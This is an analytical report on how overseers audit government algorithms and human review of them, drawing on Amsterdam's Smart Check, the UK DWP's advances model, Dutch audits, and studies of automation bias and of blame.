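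An overseer can also compare how often the system makes mistakes about each group. She needs to know who belongs to which group, but many agencies don't record ethnicity or disability reliably. She also needs to know the right answer in each case. If an official refuses a visa because the applicant seems likely to overstay, nobody learns whether he would have gone home. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. An agency can investigate a random sample of low-risk cases to find out what it is missing, but to learn about the people it refuses, it would have to approve some of them.

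An overseer can also have people check a random sample of decisions by hand, which works whether an official or a program made them. DWP estimates fraud and error by sampling claims. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the benefits DWP has sampled make up 91% of its benefit spending. DWP estimates that officials' mistakes led to £1.1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2025–26.

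People who check cases by hand still have to decide who made each mistake. When a claimant fails to declare another benefit, DWP sometimes blames the claimant even though its own records show the benefit. The auditors have objected to this since 2018–19. They have also qualified the department's accounts (formally recorded a problem with them) for 38 years in a row because of fraud and error. Overpayments of Universal Credit have fallen recently, but the rate of overpayment due to official error has barely changed since 2019–20. The head of the National Audit Office now thinks that getting total fraud and error below his 1% benchmark is unfeasible under the present system, and he is considering a higher benchmark.

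### Nine Dutch algorithms

Auditors may first need to find out whether an agency can test its own system. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covered systems that the auditors chose partly for their risk and impact on the public. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors had drawn one up the year before in consultation with agencies, and they assessed each system against it. The audit mainly checked the agencies' controls rather than counting wrong decisions.

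Three of the nine systems met every requirement. One decides whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to number plates, and the third checks benefit payments. The police did not check for bias in the system they used to predict where crime would happen. The office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. It had also outsourced the algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

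The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that, in response to the findings, the junior minister for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings, but the auditors called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". They also warned that switching off an algorithm has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

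In 2024 the auditors surveyed AI use across the central government. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that they counted 433 systems that the government was using or had tested. Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half, and had put only 5% in the official register. Many of the systems were experiments, but the figures suggest that few agencies had followed the 2022 advice.

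### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went much further than these agencies. Its caseworkers screen each application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer, better-targeted investigations. It was also anxious to avoid discrimination after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

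It developed a scoring model called Smart Check to replace the caseworkers' screening. The model used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. An overseer who re-ran cases with only the nationality changed would therefore have found no bias.

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project. The city gave them several versions of the model and its code. For privacy reasons, it ran their tests on the real cases itself and sent back only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required some trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results. Rotterdam had been much less open about its welfare model. Lighthouse Reports spent two years seeking its code and data,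 and city officials said they had never run code to test whether the model singled out vulnerable groups.

The first version of Smart Check was biased against foreigners by some measures and against Dutch citizens by another:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
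| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

These figures imply that the people who labelled the cases thought about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others needed investigating. Because the labelled rate was higher for the non-Dutch group, a flag was more often right for them, judged by those labels, even though the model also flagged a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating. When the underlying rates differ, making a model fairer by one measure tends to make it less fair by another. The 60% may reflect past caseworkers' prejudices.

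Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. Foreigners were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

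The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before they introduce a model. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag foreigners and men.

The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had needed investigating, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to the others. They did the reverse among applicants who had not needed investigating. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew. In the city's tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the city's caseworkers.

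A committee that represented welfare recipients still wanted the city to stop. Its members had persuaded the developers to drop some facts, including age, but they thought it disproportionate to score every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023, and didn't tell its elected council until the month the pilot was due to start.

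In the pilot, the bias changed direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than the caseworkers at choosing cases that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests the developers set the threshold for a flag too low. Selective labels may have contributed to this. The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had found something, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

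Some of the bias in the pilot may have been chance, because it covered only about 1,600 applications. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, detecting the gap would take about 3,200 people of each sex under the formula. If it wrongly flagged 30% of men, with the same relative gap, 800 of each would be enough. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city also couldn't compare the model with caseworkers, because the model had replaced their screening. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says discrimination can only be established once it has happened. That is a good argument for small pilots, but the evidence from them is likely to be weak.

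These findings led Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, to end the model's pilot in November 2023. Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, though its own analysis had found that they were also biased, against women and Dutch citizens. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register, now lists the model as out of use. But the entry still describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it does not report what the pilot found.

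### Britain's Universal Credit advances

DWP uses a scoring model to look for fraud among requests for advances. An official reviews each request that the model rates as high risk and decides whether to pay.

The department was slow to publish information on how the model treats different groups. Public Law Project, a legal charity, complains in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department mentioned a fairness analysis without releasing the results. An analysis that the charity obtained through a freedom-of-information request found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department promised to publish its analyses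 after Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also criticised it.

The analysis DWP published in July 2025 covers a year of requests. It compares how often the model refers people in each group to an official, and how often the official then refuses to pay, which DWP counts as a correct referral. The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer people aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but referrals of the older group were 0.58 times as likely to be correct.

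It was also 2.27 times as likely to refer foreigners as British nationals, and its referrals were about equally likely to be right for both groups. Suppose it refers 100 of every 10,000 British requests and half of those referrals are wrong. On DWP's ratios, it would refer 227 of every 10,000 foreign requests, and about 117 of those would be wrong, compared with 50 for the British. By Amsterdam's measure, foreigners would bear more than twice the burden. The burden here is usually small, because the median delay for people who were referred and then paid was one day.

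The department had usable data on age but not on the other eight characteristics that British equality law protects. Claimants don't have to answer its questions about those, and fewer than 70% of the claimants the model referred had given a usable answer. The published analysis therefore can't show whether the model treats people differently because of their race or disability. The department also has no record of which requests were fraudulent that is independent of its officials' decisions. If officials were more suspicious of foreigners and refused their requests without good reason, the model would seem more accurate about foreigners than it was.

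DWP calculates that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample of requests, which it says combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, the model could be at most twice as good as the sample, because the model had chosen that half. DWP must have weighted the results or taken the same percentage of each kind, but outsiders can't tell which from its description. They also can't tell whether the model is fairer than staff, because DWP compared it with chance and not with cases chosen by officials.

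The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. In December 2025, DWP published its record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. In it, DWP says that it retrains the model if it finds disparities, but does not say that it has done so. DWP withheld most technical details, including the version and the training data.

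Even a fair system may not be worth having. Peter Schofield, then DWP's most senior civil servant, said in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then rejected. He thought DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud, but the department doesn't formally check requests at random to measure what proportion are fraudulent. Narayanan thinks efforts to make algorithms fair have prevented little harm, partly because auditors of hiring software, for example, compare groups without testing whether the software works. The committee's questions about savings therefore usefully supplement a fairness analysis.

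Other overseers have since asked about DWP's models. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the department showed IMA confidential information and assured it that nationality was not one of the model's risk factors. IMA was satisfied with this and with DWP's other safeguards. But Smart Check did not use nationality either, and DWP's own analysis had found that the department's model referred foreigners more than twice as often.

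In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the results were for each protected group. The answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures for any group. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had already found disparities in internal documents about several pilot tools, according to its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*.

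### Caputo's proposal to reward good audits

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) wants American courts to give agencies a reason to audit their systems well. He thinks government has long been in a "capability-accountability trap". It needs experts to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and the public can't easily follow what the experts do. Courts have responded by demanding records and procedures, which have become a burden. A recent change to one number in an air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

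The Supreme Court has recently tried to make government easier to follow by moving power away from expert agencies. In 2024, for example, it stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Caputo thinks this shift makes government less capable. He argues that AI could make government more capable and easier to scrutinize, because agencies could use AI to process claims and comments while overseers used it to search the records and identify the assumptions behind a decision.

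Caputo proposes three changes to the law. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system it used, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If it updated a system so much that it in effect amended a rule, it would have to go through a new legal process, which would address Citron's complaint that programmers change rules without consulting anyone. And courts would practise "deference to audit", giving more weight to an agency's decisions if it had tested its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. He expects this to reduce the cost of oversight, since one good test can cover many decisions.

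The European audits offer some support for the dossier. Amsterdam disclosed something similar, which outsiders used to check the city's results and find a bias against parents that the city had not looked for. DWP's public record has headings for much of the same information, but the department left most of them blank. A dossier would be more useful than that record if a court or an auditor could demand all of it. Some of the Dutch agencies would have had trouble completing one because they did not know who had access to their systems.

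The requirement for a new process is less reliable. Amsterdam's reweighting changed which groups the model wrongly flagged, so it should probably count as a material change. But the bias changed direction again in the pilot, when the city applied the reweighted model to new applicants. In Australia, the software stayed the same after the law changed. If only an update triggers a new process, neither problem would lead to one. The monitoring recorded in a dossier might reveal them, but only if someone read it and compared it with the current law.

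Whether courts should defer to an audit depends on who sets its standards. Amsterdam and DWP measured fairness differently, and a model can pass one of their tests and fail the other. A court that asked only whether DWP had analysed its model carefully might defer to its finding of "minimal concerns", even though the department had data on only one protected characteristic and had not yet fixed the disparities it found. Waldman warned of this danger, that judges would accept a procedure as proof of a good result. The standards would have to specify which groups an agency must test, how large a disparity it may leave, and how soon it must act.

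The audits provide only mixed evidence that AI can make government both more capable and more open. Smart Check made Amsterdam's screening more open and led the city to examine its caseworkers, but it did not choose cases noticeably better than they did. DWP's model finds fraud better than chance, though it has directly saved little money and many of its details are secret. The Dutch systems that passed every test come closest to what Caputo wants, and at least one of them does the fairly simple job of matching fines to number plates.

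These audits did not test Caputo's main hope that general-purpose AI will help overseers understand complicated records. He believes his basic framework could work with current technology, but is unsure whether politicians will adopt it or whether agencies and courts could apply it well. AI could certainly make it easier to search a 200-page explanation or re-run thousands of cases. But it can't reliably supply the ethnicity of claimants who declined to state it, or show how people would have behaved if an official had not refused them.

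## Checking whether the official who signed made the decision

Many governments rely on an official's signature to keep a person answerable for decisions that software helps make, as Britain does with benefit advances and Canada does with visa refusals. But a signature proves only that someone approved the result. An overseer also needs to know whether the official considered the case or just accepted the software's answer.

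### Four signs of a real review

An overseer can check how long the official spent on the case, how often she overrides the software, whether she saw the underlying evidence, and whether she had the power to decide differently. Each of these checks is useful but can mislead.

The time an official spends on a case can reveal a sham review more reliably than it can confirm a real one. An official who signs 200 decisions in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, so if a file takes ten minutes to read, she cannot have read them all. But an official who spends ten minutes on a case may have spent nine of them waiting for a slow database or typing up the refusal that the software recommended.

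The override rate can make an official's review look better or worse than it is. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 are wrong. One official overrides exactly those 50 and gets every decision right. Another overrides 50 at random. On average, she corrects two or three mistakes and reverses 47 or 48 correct recommendations, leaving about 95 wrong decisions. Both have an override rate of 5%. A third official who signs everything has a rate of zero and makes 50 wrong decisions, fewer than the second official.

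An official who sees only the software's account of a case cannot check it against the evidence. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, one participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, but the summary described something completely different. The social worker noticed because she read the summary, and the participant thought that the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan. A log can show that an official opened the original file, but not that she read it.

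An official may have the power to overrule an automated system only on paper. Reviewers should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's (2025) summary of *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Smaller obstacles can matter too. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval, a busy official has a good reason to agree.

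### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot do what any of these policies require.

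An agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token human reviewer. The restriction also doesn't cover the many systems that already have a human reviewer, including most of those used in criminal justice and child welfare.

Green argues that giving the reviewer real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Automation bias can lead them to follow a mistaken recommendation, or to miss a problem because the computer raised no alert. London police officers using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges have often made the opposite mistake, overriding recommendations to release defendants. Several studies found that judges were harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score.

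The policies that demand "meaningful" involvement do not define it precisely. They generally expect reviewers to understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. But in some experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Automation bias has also persisted after training, which weakens the case for Citron's proposal to train hearing officers.

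Green thinks the task itself is part of the difficulty. An agency often buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a poor system seem acceptable. His example is *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges could use risk scores in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors in the scores, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score that never changes a sentence is pointless, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

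Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its output. Green replies that an agency whose algorithm needs frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

His survey shows what the policies contain, but his case against them relies on research from many settings. Some of that research is about older kinds of automation, and many of the experiments tested members of the public. He also cites an evaluation of Allegheny County's child welfare score, in which staff did override many of the algorithm's errors. More direct evidence about officials is mixed.

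### Choosing which teacher to dismiss

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked 605 Dutch citizens to imagine sitting on a school board and choosing which of three teachers would lose her job. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted her performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to rely on.

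The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. In the algorithm group, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% in the consultant group. The first figure should have been higher if people defer more to algorithms than to consultants. A second experiment, with 904 citizens, also found no significant difference.

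In the second experiment, some participants saw the lowest score next to the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed this teacher, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch name. They seemed more willing to accept advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or consultants. This evidence is fairly weak, because the difference is statistically significant only in a test for an effect in the predicted direction.

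The third experiment involved 1,345 Dutch civil servants. Only 4.8% followed the score when it came from an algorithm, compared with 8.6% when it came from consultants. They were also less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had the Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the Dutch government weeks earlier, had made participants wary. Many of them mentioned it. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was small enough to be due to chance.

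These results count against the idea that officials automatically obey a computer. But the researchers put the evidence against the score in the same small table as the score. Automation bias is partly a failure to look for such evidence, and an official with a backlog may not search a long file for it. The experiments also found that people did not defer more to algorithms than to human experts, or the reverse, but this doesn't establish how much an official would defer to either at work.

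If the effect of stereotypes is real, an agency's overall override rate would not show it. An official could override 10% of recommendations while mostly correcting the ones that were unfair to people like herself. Green recommends that agencies compare overrides across racial groups, which would make this easier to detect.

### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which means missing court or being arrested again. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, but the judges often override it.

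The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to find out whether the overrides help. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of the 80 commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores, including some people the judge detained. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released, which is again the problem of selective labels.

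The researchers could get around this because the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release more of the low-scoring defendants than others do. The researchers measured how misconduct in this group changed as judges released more of it, and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released the whole group. If they estimated that 14 of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release would have committed misconduct, the real judge's overrides led to more misconduct.

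By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance. But 10% of the judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar records, so an overseer could not have told them apart by counting overrides. The researchers found signs that the two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been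 arrested for a serious violent offence.

The estimates depend on the trend continuing beyond the cases the researchers could observe, though they got similar results with several methods. Misconduct is a fair test here because the law allows these judges to consider little else. It would be harder to check a welfare officer's decision about whether someone had a "reasonable excuse", because no later event shows whether she was right.

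These judges often overrode the algorithm and made worse decisions as a result. An overseer therefore has to check separately whether an official made the decision and whether her involvement improved it. A judge who overrides the algorithm has at least made a choice that someone can ask her to justify.

Other judges ignore the software altogether. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found this among judges in Pennsylvania who were asked how they used the state's new risk tool for sentencing. These judges plainly made the decisions themselves, but someone who found a risk score in the file might blame the tool for a harsh sentence, or credit it with a consistency it had not produced.

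### Officials who use language models

Officials often start using language models without waiting for their agencies to provide them. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that staff had driven the use of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini more than institutions had. Frontline workers used such tools at least as much as their colleagues but knew less about the rules. The survey recruited people online, so it may over-represent people comfortable with computers.

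Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested what happens when a chatbot gives bad advice. They put 45 difficult questions about food stamps to 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Some had no help. The others saw a suggestion with each question, and it appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance and controlled how many were wrong.

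Caseworkers without help answered 49% of the questions correctly, while those with a nearly perfect chatbot averaged 76%. But a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. The drop was largest on easy questions, which about 75% of unaided caseworkers got right. A wrong suggestion cut that share by roughly two-thirds.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its actual accuracy. Experienced caseworkers did little better than others.

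An overseer who only timed them would have noticed no difference, because the median time per question was 37 seconds with the chatbot and 38 without it.

These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. The researchers also asked them not to use Google or other tools, so they could not look up an answer they doubted. An official who had time to consult the policy manual might catch more mistakes.

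In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight adjudicators who decide claims for Colorado's unemployment insurance programme wrote follow-up questions to workers and employers about 200 old cases. In some weeks a language model suggested topics and drafted the questions, and in others the adjudicators worked without it.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said it was important to edit its drafts. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per case, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Quality reviewers who didn't know which questions came from which weeks had no clear preference. The tool may have helped two of the adjudicators, who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. An agency that relied on a staff survey would have concluded that it helped everyone.

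The reviewers also compared the adjudicators' unaided work with the questions the agency had sent when the cases were live. They preferred the trial version 56% of the time and the original 26%. The adjudicators in the trial may have been unusually skilled, or they may have done better because they had no backlog and knew they were being watched. An official who reviews software carefully during a test may therefore be less careful in everyday work.

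### Testing the reviewer before buying the software

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would move the main check from the official who signs to the agency that chooses the system. He doesn't want governments to remove human reviewers or abandon algorithms. Institutional oversight would apply to high-stakes decisions and have two stages.

First, the agency would have to justify the system in writing. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

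| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm not shown to be trustworthy** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only if research shows it helps | People alone |
| **Algorithm shown to be trustworthy** | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only if research shows it helps |

If the agency wanted people and software to work together, it would need evidence that they could. It would test the combination in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it, and keep monitoring them afterwards. It could also try to improve the review, for example by making officials record a preliminary decision before they see the software's recommendation.

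The second stage is approval by the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and can refuse to approve the technology. Federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they do with new rules.

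The experiments with officials are the most valuable part of this. Gosciak and colleagues have shown how an agency might run one. It could give its staff invented cases, so that no claimant suffers, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, and count how many the staff catch. Unlike the override rate, this would measure how often staff catch errors, because the agency would know which recommendations were wrong.

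The Colorado trial suggests that such a test will probably make reviewers look better than they are, so the agency should repeat it without warning once the system is in use. Testing also takes staff away from real claims. A council that approves a system in March cannot tell a claimant whether anyone read her file in October, so she would still need a record of what the official saw and did.

The bail study also complicates the proposal because a test that reported only the average would have favoured automating the decisions. The city would then have lost the better decisions of the judges who improved on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled people and, where that fails, limiting the discretion of the least skilled.

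### When the law counts a decision as automated

British law gives people extra protection when nobody meaningfully reviews a decision. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The person affected must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the regulator says the reform replaced "a prohibition with exceptions" with "a right of challenge with safeguards".

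These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the result. An agency therefore has an incentive to say its reviewers were meaningfully involved. A claimant who disagrees would need to know how long the official spent on the case and what she looked at, but the agency holds that information.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, published draft guidance on this in March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the guidance says the reviewer must look at the decision while it can still be changed, be able to alter it, understand the system's limitations, and take the relevant information into account. These requirements are sensible, but they don't guarantee a better decision, since the bail judges would arguably have met most of them. In an assessment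 published that May, ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were applying meaningful involvement inconsistently.

EDPS (2026) similarly says in a checklist for EU institutions that how well oversight works depends on its design and on how people carry it out. It calls for more formal and robust checks where the risk to people is high.

The EU's Court of Justice has looked beyond the person who formally decides. In 2023 it treated a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA as a decision because a bank relied on it heavily. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank decided. If the judges had accepted this, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score as an automated decision. The applicant could have questioned the bank, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

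This makes it harder for two organisations to pass responsibility back and forth. It also gives the override rate a better use. A low rate is good evidence of how heavily officials relied on the software, though it can't show whether they were right to agree with it. But the case concerned a separate company, and it is less clear how far the reasoning applies when one agency both produces the score and makes the decision.

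An Australian court reached a different result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office sent a taxpayer a letter that seemed to let him settle his debt, including interest, with a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office later demanded more interest. An official had typed some details into a template and a computer had produced the letter, but nobody had considered whether to waive the interest.

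Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process. The tax office could therefore demand the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt now that more decisions are automated.

Under the majority's approach, if an official sends out a computer's answer without thinking, the agency may be able to disown it, and the person who relied on it bears the loss. Some Australian laws prevent this by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, as in the benefit cancellations.

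### A duty to ask whether the software works

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older British rule could help people Article 22C doesn't cover. (Aziz Huq, who rejected a general right to a human decision, is a different author.) The rule comes from a 1976 House of Lords decision in a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester.

A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which choose pupils by ability. The education minister ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He thought it was unreasonable to try to select pupils in the short time left, since teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information he needs to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether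 the council could select pupils reasonably without their help.

Samiul Huq wants courts to apply the duty to make reasonable inquiries when AI materially influences an official's decision. The authority would have to inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it had to find out would depend on the law it was applying and how heavily it relied on the system.

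Suppose a model flags a request for a benefit advance and the official refuses it mainly because of the flag. A judge could ask whether the department knew how often such flags were wrong. If it had never checked, the refusal might be unlawful even though a person made it. The official would not have to test the model herself, which she might be unable to do if Green is right about reviewers' limits.

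The duty is easier to meet than it sounds. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court explained that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. A department with a favourable but incomplete analysis might pass this test.

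Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority depends on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision. On either view, a judge could examine what the authority knew about its software without having to establish what the official was thinking when she signed.

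## Making officials bear the consequences

A court that finds an automated decision unlawful can usually cancel it, as a judge did with the humanities grants. The claimant may get her money back, but the official who signed the decision and the manager who bought the software may lose nothing. Critics of automation fear that these people can now escape consequences more easily by blaming the machine. Whether they can depends on how voters, judges and legislators react when a decision turns out badly.

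### Whether the public excuses an official who follows a machine

In 2021 and 2022, researchers asked three samples of Americans, about 4,200 people in all, to read about a judge who sentenced a repeat drunk driver to probation. The man then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm had recommended probation and the judge had agreed, or that it had recommended prison and the judge had overruled it. All participants rated how much they blamed the judge.

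Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. In the first two samples, participants blamed a judge who followed it about 9% more, and a judge who overruled it about 6% more, than a judge who decided alone. In the third sample, neither difference was statistically significant. The effects were small even in the first two samples, and they did not change how likely participants were to vote for the judge. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. They reacted in much the same way when the advice came from a probation officer.

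Answers in the third survey suggest a reason. Participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. When the judge had overruled the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least.

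*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,483 Dutch citizens. Participants held a public organisation just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by its staff. But they held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside company had. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to buy its software, even though it may understand a purchased system less well.

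A laboratory experiment suggests the opposite. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles. Each person then chose whether to let their own answers or a substitute's determine another participant's bonus. The substitute was a person for about half the group and an algorithm for the rest, and the algorithm made mistakes as often as people did. Participants could then raise or cut, by up to €4, the pay of whoever had made this choice for them.

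If the choice led to a bad result, participants gave an average of €0.85 to someone who had relied on her own answers and €1.30 to someone who had relied on the algorithm. When the substitute was a person, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a gap that could easily have been due to chance. This suggests that people are more lenient when someone relies on a machine than when she relies on another person, but the evidence is weak because Feier and colleagues tested each gap separately and did not test whether one was larger than the other. Participants did not seem to expect this leniency. Of those who could use the algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could use the human substitute, and this difference could also have been chance.

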